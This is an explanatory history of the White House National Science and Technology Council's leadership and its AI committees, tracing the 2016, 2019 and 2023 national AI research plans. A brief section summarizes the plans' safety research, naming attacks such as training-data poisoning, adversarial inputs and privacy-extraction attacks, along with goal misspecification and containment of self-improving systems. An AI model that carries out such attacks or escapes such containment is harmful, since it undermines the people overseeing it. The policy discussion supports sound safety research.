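# Who Has Led the White House National Science and Technology Council and Its AI Committees, 2016 to 2026

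## What the council is and what its leaders do

The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) is the cabinet-level body through which US presidents coordinate science and technology policy across federal agencies. President Bill Clinton created it by executive order on November 23, 1993. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the White House office that advises the president on science, manages the council, and OSTP staff do its daily work with agency officials. Since 2016, the council's committees have issued the national plans for federal research on artificial intelligence (AI).

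The council exists because many departments and agencies fund federal research, each with its own mission and budget. *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2023), by the Congressional Research Service, traces the difficulty of coordinating them largely to the 1940s, when science agencies multiplied in an ad hoc way. Presidents tried a series of interagency bodies. Eisenhower (1959) set up the Federal Council for Science and Technology in *Executive Order 10807*, arguing that "closer cooperation among Federal agencies" would help solve common problems and improve planning. A successor, the Federal Coordinating Council for Science, Engineering, and Technology, lasted from the Ford administration to that of George H. W. Bush. Clinton placed its duties under the NSTC.

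### The order of 1993

Clinton's *Executive Order 12881*, reproduced in full by the American Presidency Project, made the president chairman and gave seats to the vice president, six cabinet secretaries (Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, State and Interior), and the heads of NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The president's assistants for science, national security, economic policy and domestic policy also sit on the council. By 2008 the members also included the secretaries of Agriculture, Labor, Transportation, Education and Homeland Security, the director of central intelligence and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Executive Order 12881 of November 23, 1993 As Amended* (1993).

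The order gives the council five functions. It is to coordinate science and technology policymaking, keep decisions and programs consistent with the president's stated goals, and help carry out the president's agenda across the government. It is also to ensure that agencies consider science and technology when developing and carrying out policy, and to further international cooperation. All agencies, including those without a seat on the council, must coordinate science and technology policy through it and share information with it about their research budget requests.

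The president presides over the council's meetings. If the president is absent, the vice president presides, and if both are absent, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, often called the science adviser, presides.

### Why the rosters name a different chair

NSTC reports include a roster of the council's chair, its executive director and the co-chairs of the committee responsible for the report. The "Chair" listed there is an OSTP official, whose job is different from the role of chair that the order gives the president.

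Emily Blevins (2023), in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a report for the Congressional Research Service, found that the council rarely meets with the president or cabinet-level officials present. Leading it therefore mostly means managing staff, committees and documents, which the OSTP director does. Both the first Trump administration and the Biden administration identified the OSTP director as NSTC chair. The White House's *National Science and Technology Council* page now separates chairing the council from leading it, describing the council as "chaired by the President and led by" the science adviser and OSTP director.

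Clinton's order names the science adviser, not the OSTP director, and the two are separate appointments. Congress created the director's post in 1976, and the Senate must confirm the director. The president chooses the science adviser without Senate confirmation. One person often holds both titles, as Arati Prabhakar did under President Biden, but Blevins notes that the directors under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term did not. Kelvin Droegemeier, director in Trump's first term, still managed the council, although the order does not expressly allow a director to preside without the adviser's title.

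The working chair does not have to be the director of OSTP. The National Science and Technology Council's *Strategy for American Leadership in Advanced Manufacturing* (2018) lists Ted Wackler as chair and gives his title as deputy chief of staff and assistant director of OSTP. "Chair" on a roster is best read as the person then in charge at OSTP for council business.

### The executive director

An executive director, who ranks below the chair, runs the council day to day. The post is described in the undated charter of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), in which most committee terms end on December 31, 2021, but the order does not mention it. Under the charter, the committees report to and take direction from the executive director and a deputy executive director. The committees help agencies plan together, propose federal priorities, direct the groups beneath them and help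 get documents through NSTC clearance. A draft research plan therefore passes through people who report to the executive director before it is published.

The executive director has a good deal of influence over process but, under the charter, no final say over substance. Committee co-chairs, with the endorsement of the council's principals, recommend action on major research issues to the OSTP director, who approves or declines the recommendations.

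The Senate does not confirm the executive director. According to the Congressional Research Service, the OSTP positions that need confirmation are the director and up to four associate directors, one of whom the president may designate chief technology officer. Neither the order nor the charter contains a rule for appointing an executive director, which in effect leaves the choice to the White House. The 2018 roster lists the executive director at the time, Chloe Kontos, under "Staff".

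An executive director also manages many people who are employed by other agencies. Blevins, citing OSTP's own count, reports that in February 2020, 34 of the office's 71 workers were detailees, civil servants on temporary loan from agencies that kept paying them. Only 21 were OSTP career staff.

### From council to working group

Most of the council's work happens several levels below the cabinet. Blevins describes the members of its committees and subcommittees as generally sub-cabinet officials and lower-ranking staff. The charter sets up six primary committees and two special ones, the Select Committee on AI and a committee on research environments. Each committee oversees subcommittees on narrower subjects. The Committee on Technology, for example, has had ones for advanced manufacturing, nanotechnology, and machine learning and AI.

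The next level is the working groups, whose members are technical specialists. For example, the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) coordinates federal computing research. Agency representatives on the NITRD subcommittee steer the program, while agency experts meet in working groups on particular fields and help set research priorities. A coordination office hosts the meetings and prepares strategic plans and annual reports to Congress.

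The council's structure changes over time. In the Obama years, NITRD and the AI subcommittee both sat under the Committee on Technology. The charter puts NITRD under the Committee on Science and Technology Enterprise, which the council formed in July 2018, while the AI subcommittee stayed under the Committee on Technology. The charter also sets termination dates for the committees it establishes, so they need renewal to continue.

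### Co-chairs by agency

The charter assigns co-chairs to agencies and names no individuals. OSTP has a co-chair on every committee in this list:

| Committee | Agencies that co-chair with OSTP |
| --- | --- |
| Science | NIH, National Science Foundation |
| Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Department of Energy |
| Homeland and National Security | Defense, Health and Human Services |
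| Environment | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, Interior, Environmental Protection Agency |
| STEM Education | NASA, National Science Foundation |
| Science and Technology Enterprise | NIST, Energy, National Science Foundation |
| Research Environment (joint committee) | NIST, Energy, NIH, National Science Foundation |

The charter doesn't give a reason for this, but the seats probably go to these agencies because they have a large stake in the subject, along with the staff and money that the council lacks. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, works on measurement and technical standards, and the Energy Department runs the national laboratories. Assigning the seat to an agency also lets an under secretary's successor take over without anyone rewriting the charter.

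The Obama-era White House's *NSTC Committee on Technology* page gives Thomas Kalil as chair and Randy Paris as executive secretary, both of OSTP. It names no second chair, although a line about membership refers to "Co-Chairs." The page lists the AI subcommittee, so it dates from May 2016 or later. It gives no dates of service, so it doesn't show when Kalil became chair or who chaired the committee from 2009.

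The 2018 manufacturing strategy lists co-chairs from three agencies, as the charter describes: Walter Copan, under secretary of commerce and director of NIST; Paul Dabbar, under secretary for science at the Energy Department; and Michael Kratsios of OSTP. The Senate confirmed Kratsios as director of OSTP in March 2025 by a vote of 74 to 25, according to AIP's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* page.

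For other years, the names have to come from the rosters in individual reports. The Congressional Research Service found in 2023 that OSTP kept no current public organization chart of the council, and the present White House page names neither an executive director nor any committee co-chair. The Committee on Technology was still at work in February 2026. *2026-2030 National Strategic Plan for Advanced Manufacturing* (Rudnitsky and Dai, 2026), a talk given that month, covered the manufacturing subcommittee's request for information from stakeholders for a plan still in preparation. Rudnitsky came from Commerce and Dai from Energy, the two departments that share the committee with OSTP under the charter.

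### What the council cannot do

The council has no appropriation of its own. Participating agencies pay its operating costs, which cover coordination offices, studies and administration. Each agency funds research from its own budget. Blevins puts the agencies' contributions to the council at about $12 million in fiscal year 2010 and $18 million in 2018. OSTP's tally of these contributions is called the "Pass the Hat" report. NITRD's coordination office received $4.4 million from participating agencies in fiscal 2020.

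The council also cannot order an agency to spend money. Clinton's order tells agencies to cooperate and to lend staff and office support, as far as the law permits. It allows the council only to recommend research budgets to the OMB director and to advise on the budgets agencies submit. OSTP has some influence at the start of the budget cycle, when it writes a memorandum of research priorities with OMB. Agencies then draft their requests with OSTP's advice, but OSTP reviews the finished proposals only after they reach OMB, when the two offices examine them together. The president, the OMB director and the cabinet make the final choices, and Congress then decides what to appropriate.

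For fiscal 2024 the president requested just under $8 million and 42 full-time positions for OSTP, and about $137 million and 533 positions for OMB. OMB has far broader duties, so the gap doesn't mean OSTP is underfunded, but OMB, unlike OSTP, has enough staff to review agency budgets line by line.

Congress can strengthen the council by writing its tasks into law, and it often has. The Congressional Research Service found 32 passages of the US Code that create NSTC bodies or assign them duties. A statutory duty does not always come with funding. Congress created a National AI Initiative Office within OSTP in a 2020 act and expected agencies to fund it, but in 2023 the office still had no budget. In May of that year, a federal advisory committee reported that three full-time employees on loan had staffed the office for most of its existence.

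### How well it coordinates

Some experts think the council has too little power over the agencies it coordinates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, has reviewed particular groups and plans and criticized agencies for agreeing on goals without settling who will do what or how to measure progress.

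Quantum computing is the best-documented case. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2018) reported that the council's new quantum group had a charter and a shared purpose, but had not agreed on roles and responsibilities or identified common outcomes. OSTP accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this but raised concerns about the resources it would take. GAO closed the recommendation as implemented after OSTP sent a fuller account in January 2023. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) found much the same gap in the national quantum strategy, which had no performance measures for quantum computing and listed agencies without their specific roles. In response, OSTP neither agreed nor disagreed.

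That record is relevant to AI because the quantum subcommittee's co-chairs come from OSTP, NIST, Energy and the National Science Foundation, the same four that the charter assigns to the AI subcommittee. GAO has not tested the AI plans in an equivalent way in these reviews. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ten federal oversight and advisory groups for AI and what each is supposed to do, but does not assess how well they coordinate. OSTP officials declined to meet the auditors for that review but sent written comments.

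OSTP has acted on GAO's advice, but slowly. By July 2022, it had fully implemented none of the three recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities a year earlier, and GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2022) raised the number of priorities to eight. By May 2023, OSTP had implemented one, on collaboration practices, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2023). The pace has since picked up. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a June 2026 letter to Kratsios, reported that three more had been completed within a year and four were still open. OSTP had implemented 67 percent of GAO's five-year-old recommendations, compared with 77 percent across the government. In one of the four open recommendations, which concerns the Committee on Technology's field, GAO wants the next advanced manufacturing plan to specify the measurable information that OSTP will collect from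 agencies.

The Congressional Research Service has raised the larger remedy of writing the council's structure into law, which could give the council more continuity from one president to the next. A law could also make the council less flexible, since a president can now add or drop a committee without Congress.

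## The first national AI research plan, 2016

On May 3, 2016, the Obama administration announced a new National Science and Technology Council subcommittee, the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Six weeks later the subcommittee ordered a national plan for federal AI research, and a task force of agency scientists and research managers wrote it over the summer. The council published *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016) in October.

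### The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee

Ed Felten, deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, announced the subcommittee in a White House blog post and co-chaired it with Michael Garris, a senior scientist at NIST. Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to the US chief technology officer, was its executive secretary.

According to Garris, in *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, an undated slide presentation, the subcommittee's charter ran from May 6, 2016, to July 31, 2017, and gave it seven functions:

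- advise the Committee on Technology, the council and the president's executive office on federal AI efforts
- coordinate the use of AI in the government's own operations
- support NITRD in coordinating federally funded research
- help agencies work together on policy issues such as testing, standards, training and privacy
- see that federal efforts to diversify the technical workforce included AI
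- publish a strategic plan for unclassified AI research, in consultation with NITRD
- report to federal officials on how the government and the private sector were using and developing AI

The research plan was therefore part of the subcommittee's job from the start.

The members came from 20 departments and agencies and seven White House offices, according to the roster in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a companion report on policy. The agencies ranged from the CIA and the National Security Agency to the Social Security Administration. Garris's slides, which date from December 2016 or later, list a different second co-chair, Daniel Oates, a foreign affairs officer at the State Department. They still list a co-chair from OSTP, but without a name.

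### The council's leaders under Obama

John Holdren, the science adviser and OSTP director, chaired the council in 2016. Afua Bruce, its executive director, ran it day to day. According to New America's biographical page *Afua Bruce*, she held the post from 2015 to 2017 and oversaw 100 interagency groups. With that many groups to manage, she probably did more to get the AI documents through the council than to write them. Her name is on both rosters, but the plan's acknowledgments do not list her among its contributors.

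Christyl Johnson, who came from NASA, held the post at the start of Obama's presidency. The George Washington University's *Doctoral Student Named Executive Director of the White House National Science and Technology Council* (2009) dates her appointment to February 2009. The Library of Virginia gives her term as 2008 to 2010, but the university's start date is probably right because it was published that same year. Johnson told the university that she expected the council's role to be greater than ever.

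Pedro Espina, a mechanical engineer who had spent most of his career at NIST, followed from 2010 to 2013. Both West Virginia University's *Pedro Espina* and Virginia Tech's *Pedro Espina* give those dates. He also worked at OSTP as the policy analyst for NITRD, the program that later wrote the AI plan. These biographies do not show who ran the council after Espina left in 2013 and before Bruce arrived in 2015.

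### Public workshops and comments

In May, OSTP announced four public workshops, but it co-hosted five events after adding a Palo Alto session at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit.

| Date in 2016 | Place | Subject | Hosts alongside OSTP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 24 | Seattle | Law and governance | National Economic Council, University of Washington |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | AI for social good | Association for the Advancement of AI, Computing Community Consortium |
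| June 23 | Palo Alto | Emerging topics and benefits to society | Stanford University |
| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Technology, safety and control | Carnegie Mellon University |
| July 7 | New York | Social and economic impacts | National Economic Council, New York University |

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence* on June 27, 2016, and listed Lyons as the contact. It invited comments of up to 2,000 words by July 22 on 11 topics, including safety and control, research gaps, useful training data, and prizes that might speed up socially useful applications. OSTP received 161 responses and published them on September 6.

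The notice mentioned a possible public report and OSTP's interest in recommending research directions, but not the research plan, which the subcommittee had ordered 12 days earlier. The task force still used the responses for the plan, along with material from agencies, public meetings, published work on AI, and an OMB survey of agencies that fund information technology research.

### The task force

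On June 15, the subcommittee instructed NITRD to prepare a plan that would set clear research priorities, focus on areas where industry was unlikely to invest, and address the supply of AI researchers. NITRD then formed the Task Force on Artificial Intelligence to write it.

Lynne Parker and Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force. Parker directed the National Science Foundation's division of information and intelligent systems. Matheny directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The ten other members came from NIH, NASA, the National Institute of Justice, the Energy Department, NIST, OSTP, the National Security Agency, Homeland Security, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the office of the secretary of defense. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office was the technical coordinator.

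Garris was the NIST member, so he helped both commission and write the plan. The acknowledgments also name 17 other people, five of them from the National Science Foundation, who helped write, edit and review it. They do not show who wrote which part, so no passage can safely be credited to Parker, Matheny or anyone else.

Bryan Biegel and James Kurose co-chaired the NITRD Subcommittee, the task force's parent body. Kurose led computer science at the National Science Foundation. According to NITRD's newsletter, Biegel became director of the NITRD coordination office, and therefore co-chair, in August 2016. Garris dates the drafting from June to September, so it was well under way by then.

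NITRD gives October 12 as the plan's release date. The letter presenting the plan in the National Science and Technology Council document, signed by Biegel and Kurose, is dated October 13. They wrote that the White House had ordered the plan as one of the actions announced on May 3. The Computing Community Consortium (2016), an organization of computing researchers that had co-hosted the June 7 workshop, noted that the plan received less press than the companion report.

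### Funding what industry would not

The task force mainly prioritized research that industry was unlikely to fund. It drew on the economics of public goods. A company may not profit from research that benefits everyone, including its competitors, so companies tend to do too little of it. The task force assumed that industry's investment in AI would keep growing but that some important areas would still be underfunded.

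It said the government should therefore emphasize two kinds of work. One was AI for purposes outside consumer markets, such as public health, criminal justice, social welfare, environmental sustainability and national security. The other was long-term research. The task force noted that the foundations of deep learning, the method behind much recent progress in AI, dated to the 1960s and took more than 30 years to produce results.

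Federal money could also start research that industry later took over. DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns program developed technology for military command posts and encouraged its commercial use. Siri Inc. formed in 2007 to sell the technology, and Apple bought the company in 2010.

The test depends on a guess about what companies will do, and the plan has no procedure for checking that guess or for withdrawing from an area once companies move in. According to the plan, the government invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified research on AI-related technologies in 2015. This is only a rough baseline for federal spending, because it excludes classified work and "AI-related" is a loose category.

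According to the companion report, the main funders of this unclassified research were DARPA, the National Science Foundation, NIH, the Office of Naval Research and IARPA. Four of the five had someone on the task force, so the people setting priorities knew the research programs well but also had an interest in seeing them grow.

### The seven strategies

The task force set out seven strategies, which the later updates of the plan reused. Their order does not indicate priority.

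| Strategy | What the task force wanted |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Long-term investment | Basic research that may take ten years or more to pay off, including work on perception, the theoretical limits of AI and general-purpose AI |
| 2. Human-AI collaboration | Systems that add to human abilities, with better interfaces and language processing |
| 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | Systems whose decisions are fair and open to inspection, and ways to build ethical reasoning into them |
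| 4. Safety and security | Systems that are reliable, dependable and trustworthy |
| 5. Shared datasets and environments | Good data, test facilities and open-source software that many researchers can use |
| 6. Standards and benchmarks | Common tests and measures for comparing AI systems |
| 7. Research workforce | Better information on the supply of AI researchers and the demand for them |

The task force thought most AI systems would work with people instead of replacing them, and a 2016 competition in detecting the spread of breast cancer shows why. The best AI system had an error rate of 7.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for a pathologist looking at the same images. Combining the two lowered the rate to 0.5 percent.

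### Strategy 4: safety and security

Strategy 4 starts from the principle that an AI system should not go into widespread use without assurance that it will operate safely, securely and under control. The task force gave four reasons why this is hard:

- The world is too complex to test exhaustively, so a system may meet conditions that its designers never considered.
- A system that keeps learning after its release may develop behavior that is difficult to predict.
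- Human goals are hard to translate into computer instructions, so the goals a programmer gives a system may differ from the ones the programmer had in mind. The plan calls this "goal misspecification."
- People respond to a system in different ways, and those differences can affect its safety.

The task force then described five areas for research, beginning with explainability. It wanted systems that could explain their own results. Many AI systems, including those based on deep learning, don't show users how they reached a result. This is a serious problem in medicine, where doctors need to justify a diagnosis. Some older techniques, such as decision trees, provide explanations but are generally less accurate.

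The second area was trust. Users of widely trusted systems, such as a vehicle's manual controls, can usually see how the system works, accept its outputs, have it evaluated, rely on it to act as they intended, and take back control when they want to. The task force gave operators some of the responsibility, since they need enough training to know a system's limits.

Verification and validation came third. Verification establishes that a system meets its formal specifications, and validation that it meets its users' needs. A system built to the wrong specifications can pass verification and still fail validation. Designers cannot foresee every situation for systems that run alone for long periods, so such systems may need to detect, diagnose and repair their own faults. The task force described NASA software that detects faults by learning a system's normal operation and flagging departures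 from it. Lockheed Martin spent $70,000 testing the software on a C-130 transport plane and almost immediately recovered ten times that through lower maintenance costs and fewer delays.

The task force's fourth area was security, where it concentrated on attacks specific to AI. An attacker might contaminate the data a system learns from, modify its algorithms, or slightly change an object so that the system fails to recognize it, as when a person wears a prosthetic to fool a facial recognition system.

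The last area, long-term safety and value alignment, takes up a single paragraph. It deals with "recursive self-improvement," in which software substantially rewrites itself without human programmers. The task force called for four lines of research:

- systems that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals
- ways to confine a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system can infer what its users value or intend
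- values that provably survive the system's changes to itself

This was an unusual subject for a government research plan, but the task force was drawing on a debate under way at the time. Its sources for Strategy 4 included *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that Dario Amodei and colleagues had published earlier in 2016. Strategy 4 sets no budget, deadline or lead agency for any of the five areas, so agencies could agree with it without funding any of the work.

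### What the plan asked agencies to do

Biegel and Kurose wrote that the plan did not define research agendas for individual agencies, which would continue to set priorities according to their missions, legal powers and budgets. They expected agencies to coordinate so that the government's research as a whole matched the plan.

The plan ends with two recommendations about organization. The first was for agencies to work through NITRD on a framework for carrying out Strategies 1 to 6, taking each agency's own priorities into account. It noted that new funding programs might be necessary but gave no amount. It also included a proposal that NITRD consider forming an interagency working group on AI, because none of NITRD's existing groups had the specific job of coordinating AI research.

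The second recommendation, which corresponds to Strategy 7, was for NITRD to study the AI research workforce. News reports described a shortage of experts and competition between companies and universities to hire them, but no official data existed, and the task force wanted the facts before proposing a remedy.

### The companion report on policy

*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a separate policy report, came out alongside the research plan. The subcommittee itself developed the report, and the Committee on Technology reviewed it and agreed with its contents. Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed its cover letter. The report surveys the uses of AI and the questions they raise about regulation, jobs, fairness, safety and weapons. Garris counted 23 recommendations in it, compared with two in the research plan.

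The subcommittee advised that if a product such as a car or a drone already falls under safety regulation, officials should first ask whether the current rules deal adequately with the risks that AI adds. Where new requirements would raise costs or slow useful innovations, it advised officials to look for ways to reduce that burden without making the product less safe.

In their October 2016 letter, Holdren and Smith wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match or exceed humans in broadly applicable intelligence within 20 years (by 2036).

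The Committee on Technology concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little effect on current policy. It argued that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not those concerns were justified. It said the government should deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. The argument is stronger if general AI is decades away, as the committee believed, because the government would then have time to learn from smaller problems before facing larger ones.

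## The Select Committee on AI and the updates of 2019 and 2023

The charter of the subcommittee that ordered the 2016 plan ran only until July 31, 2017. In 2018, the Trump administration reconstituted the subcommittee and placed a more senior body, the Select Committee on AI, above it. It also created the working group on AI research that the 2016 task force had proposed. These groups updated the national research plan in 2019, and their successors under President Biden updated it again in 2023.

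### Three levels

Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology policy, said his office had proposed the Select Committee earlier in 2018. Defense One's *Here’s What the White House’s AI Committee Will Focus On* dates the committee's creation to May 10. At its first meeting, on June 27, the committee set up the two levels below it.

| Group | Members | Job |
| --- | --- | --- |
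| Select Committee on AI | Agency heads and other senior officials | Sets direction and advises the White House on research priorities |
| Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee | Agency AI leaders and administrators | Carries out the committee's instructions and maintains the national research plan |
| AI Interagency Working Group | Research program managers and technical experts | Coordinates research programs and reports spending on them |

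According to NITRD, the working group's first co-chairs were Henry Kautz of the National Science Foundation and Jeff Alstott of IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The co-chairs of the 2016 task force came from the same two agencies. Kautz led the foundation's division of information and intelligent systems, as Lynne Parker had in 2016.

The working group reports to both the NITRD Subcommittee and the AI subcommittee, and the AI subcommittee reports to both the Select Committee and the Committee on Technology. Some people served in more than one of these groups, which probably helped coordination. In 2019, James Kurose of the National Science Foundation co-chaired both subcommittees, and Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office was executive secretary of the AI subcommittee and technical coordinator of the working group.

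### The Select Committee's charter and members

Under its charter from the National Science and Technology Council, the Select Committee advises the council on how to make federal AI research more effective. It has five functions:

- help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research
- recommend priorities, including research critical to national security
- encourage AI programs and partnerships with universities and companies
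- find ways to improve federal datasets and give outside researchers more access to federal data and computing
- work with other council committees and help documents get through council clearance

The charter assigns the chairs to OSTP, the National Science Foundation and DARPA. The first chairs were Kratsios, National Science Foundation director France Córdova and DARPA director Steven Walker. The other members included Walter Copan of NIST, Paul Dabbar of the Energy Department, Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, and Jason Matheny of IARPA, who had co-chaired the 2016 task force.

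Several of these officials ran agencies that pay for AI research, and OMB also had seats under the charter. The committee was therefore better placed than the 2016 task force to turn a plan into spending, although it could only advise and recommend. NIH, one of the main funders of unclassified AI research in 2015, had no seat of its own, but the co-chairs could add other agencies.

### OSTP without a director

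OSTP had no Senate-confirmed director when Kratsios and his colleagues set up the committee. President Trump left the post vacant for more than a year and a half before nominating Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist, in August 2018, according to Research & Development World. The Senate confirmed him in January 2019.

In the meantime, Ted Wackler, OSTP's deputy chief of staff, was in charge of council business. The roster in the National Science and Technology Council's *Charting a Course for Success* (2018), a plan for science and technology education published that December, lists him as acting chair but does not give a starting date. Kratsios led the work on AI and kept that role after Droegemeier arrived, so the council's chair and the lead White House official on AI were different people in 2019.

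### How officials revised the plan in 2019

The administration told the Select Committee in August 2018 to update the 2016 plan. NITRD's coordination office asked for public comments in September, and agencies made their own assessments. The committee discussed a summary of the comments at its second meeting, on November 30. According to OSTP's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018), the working group was responsible for drafting the new plan and devising a way to track its implementation.

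On February 11, 2019, Trump signed Executive Order 13859, which launched the American AI Initiative and directed agencies to prioritize AI research in their annual budgets. The National Science and Technology Council published the updated plan that June, with a cover letter from Kratsios dated June 21.

The roster lists Droegemeier as council chair and Chloé Kontos as executive director. The subcommittee had four co-chairs:

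- Lynne Parker, assistant director for AI at OSTP
- James Kurose, head of computer science at the National Science Foundation
- Charles Romine, director of NIST's information technology laboratory
- Stephen Binkley, a deputy director in the Energy Department's Office of Science

A year earlier, Kurose had held the OSTP seat and Erwin Gianchandani the National Science Foundation's.

Parker and Kurose were also on the 22-member writing team, along with Kautz and Alstott. Parker, D'Souza and Michael Garris of NIST had worked on the 2016 plan. This overlap made a sharp change of direction unlikely, and the team kept the 2016 text almost unchanged, even where details might have gone out of date. It added a shaded box of new material at the top of each of the seven original strategies.

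Nearly 50 individuals and groups, including researchers and professional societies, answered the request for comments. Several respondents endorsed each of the seven strategies, and none asked the government to drop any of them. This is fairly weak evidence that the priorities were right, because people who work in AI research have little reason to ask the government to do less of it.

As in 2016, the plan set no research agenda for any agency, a point that Kratsios made in the cover letter. It also left out regulation and other policy on how people use AI.

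### The eighth strategy: partnerships

The writers added an eighth strategy, on partnerships between the government and outside organizations, because many respondents wanted federal researchers to work more closely with companies. Private spending on AI research had risen quickly since 2016. The strategy describes four kinds of partnership:

- individual research projects
- joint programs of basic research whose results are open to everyone
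- shared research facilities and equipment
- education and training

One example was a joint program in which the National Science Foundation and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from many sectors, supported research on the social and technical sides of AI. Another was the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that gives companies pilot contracts and can follow successful ones with larger contracts.

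Partnerships fit awkwardly with the plan's original test, which was to fund research that industry would not. If a company will share the cost of a project, it might have paid for all of it anyway. Joint programs of open, basic research fit the test best, since no company can keep the results to itself. The updated plan kept the test, and Kratsios warned against unnecessarily duplicating industry's investments, but the plan does not explain how agencies should tell which partnerships pass.

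### What Congress changed

Until 2021, the Select Committee existed at the White House's discretion. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, requires the OSTP director to establish or designate an interagency committee on AI. The White House chose the Select Committee for this role and announced that it was expanding the committee and making it permanent.

The law also changed who leads the committee. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the OSTP director must co-chair it with a representative of the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation or the Energy Department. The director chooses the second co-chair, and the post rotates every year. DARPA therefore lost its co-chair post. Peter Highnam had held that post late in Trump's first term, after Walker, according to the White House's archived page on the council.

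Congress gave the committee several recurring duties. It must:

- produce a strategic plan with goals, priorities and metrics by January 1, 2023, and update it at least every three years
- propose a coordinated AI budget to OMB each year
- report to Congress each year on AI spending, with a breakdown

The budget duty brings the committee into the spending process every year, but OMB can still reject what it proposes.

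The act also made the National AI Initiative Office responsible for the committee's technical and administrative support. In an October 2023 staff list, OSTP (2023) named Wade Shen as the office's director and Mark Latonero as deputy director.

The arrangement is less permanent than the White House's announcement implied, because under the U.S. Code the National AI Initiative, which the committee coordinates, ends on January 1, 2031. A president could keep the committee after that date, but probably without the same legal duty to publish plans.

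### The 2023 update

In February 2022, OSTP asked for comments on a new plan. Eric Lander left as director that month, and Alondra Nelson was acting director until October, when Arati Prabhakar took over. The Senate had confirmed Prabhakar on September 22, according to Blevins. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* came out in May 2023, more than four months after the legal deadline.

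The rosters show how the leadership had changed:

| Post | June 2019 | May 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Council chair | Kelvin Droegemeier | Arati Prabhakar |
| Executive director | Chloé Kontos | Kei Koizumi (acting) |
| Select Committee | Michael Kratsios, France Córdova, Steven Walker | Arati Prabhakar (chair); Laurie Locascio, Sethuraman Panchanathan, Geraldine Richmond (rotating co-chairs) |
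| AI subcommittee | Lynne Parker (OSTP), James Kurose (National Science Foundation), Charles Romine (NIST), Stephen Binkley (Energy) | Tess deBlanc-Knowles (OSTP), Erwin Gianchandani (National Science Foundation), Elham Tabassi (NIST), Stephen Binkley (Energy) |
| AI working group | Jeff Alstott (IARPA), Henry Kautz (National Science Foundation) | Steven Lee (Energy), Michael Littman (National Science Foundation), Craig Schlenoff (NIST) |

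Prabhakar led both the council and the Select Committee. The new law in effect required an OSTP director who chaired the council to lead the committee too. Locascio was under secretary of commerce for standards and technology, Panchanathan directed the National Science Foundation, and Richmond was under secretary for science and innovation at the Energy Department. The law provides for one rotating co-chair at a time, but the roster lists all three and does not show whose turn it was.

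There was less turnover in the lower-profile posts. Binkley was still a co-chair of the subcommittee, although he had moved to the National Nuclear Security Administration, another part of the Energy Department. D'Souza had the same two jobs as in 2019. Both rosters list Kamie Roberts as a co-chair of the NITRD Subcommittee, and NITRD's *Kamie Roberts* lists her as director of the coordination office from August 2018 to October 2023.

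The writing team changed more between 2019 and 2023. NIST supplied 2 of the 22 writers in 2019 and 10 of the 27 in 2023, while the National Science Foundation went from four writers to one and OSTP from two to none. Judging by the roster, agency staff, especially at NIST, appear to have done most of the drafting in 2023, though the White House could still shape the text through Prabhakar and the subcommittee. Six people were on both teams, including D'Souza, who worked on all three plans.

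OSTP received more than 60 responses to its request for comments, and most discussed either the ethical, legal and social effects of AI or its safety and security. The 2023 update kept the eight strategies but revised their text directly instead of adding new material in boxes. It put more emphasis on "responsible" research and added material on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It called for research to reduce false statements and harmful biases in the output of these systems.

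### The ninth strategy: international collaboration

The 2019 Update mentioned cooperation with allies in a few lines. The 2023 Update made it a separate strategy, arguing that no country leads in every field of science and that AI research had spread to more places. The strategy calls for work with other countries on trustworthy AI, shared technical standards, researcher exchanges, and uses of AI that benefit the whole world.

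The team pointed to existing agreements. One was between the National Science Foundation and Australia's national science agency, with which the United States had begun a jointly funded program that included research on equitable and trustworthy AI. Another, with the European Commission, covered areas such as weather forecasting, emergency response and the electric grid.

The strategy also tells agencies to weigh the risks of joint research with partners in countries that might not share democratic values, and to work with allies to keep adversaries from acquiring advanced AI tools. These aims can conflict with the free exchange of ideas, which the strategy also encourages. It calls for "careful consideration" of the benefits and risks of talking to adversaries but gives no rule for deciding.

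### Safety research in the two updates

The 2019 update concentrated on attacks that researchers had recently come to understand better. Besides the deceptive inputs and corrupted training data covered in the 2016 plan, it described attacks that make a system reveal private information about its training data. The update stated that technical solutions "remain elusive."

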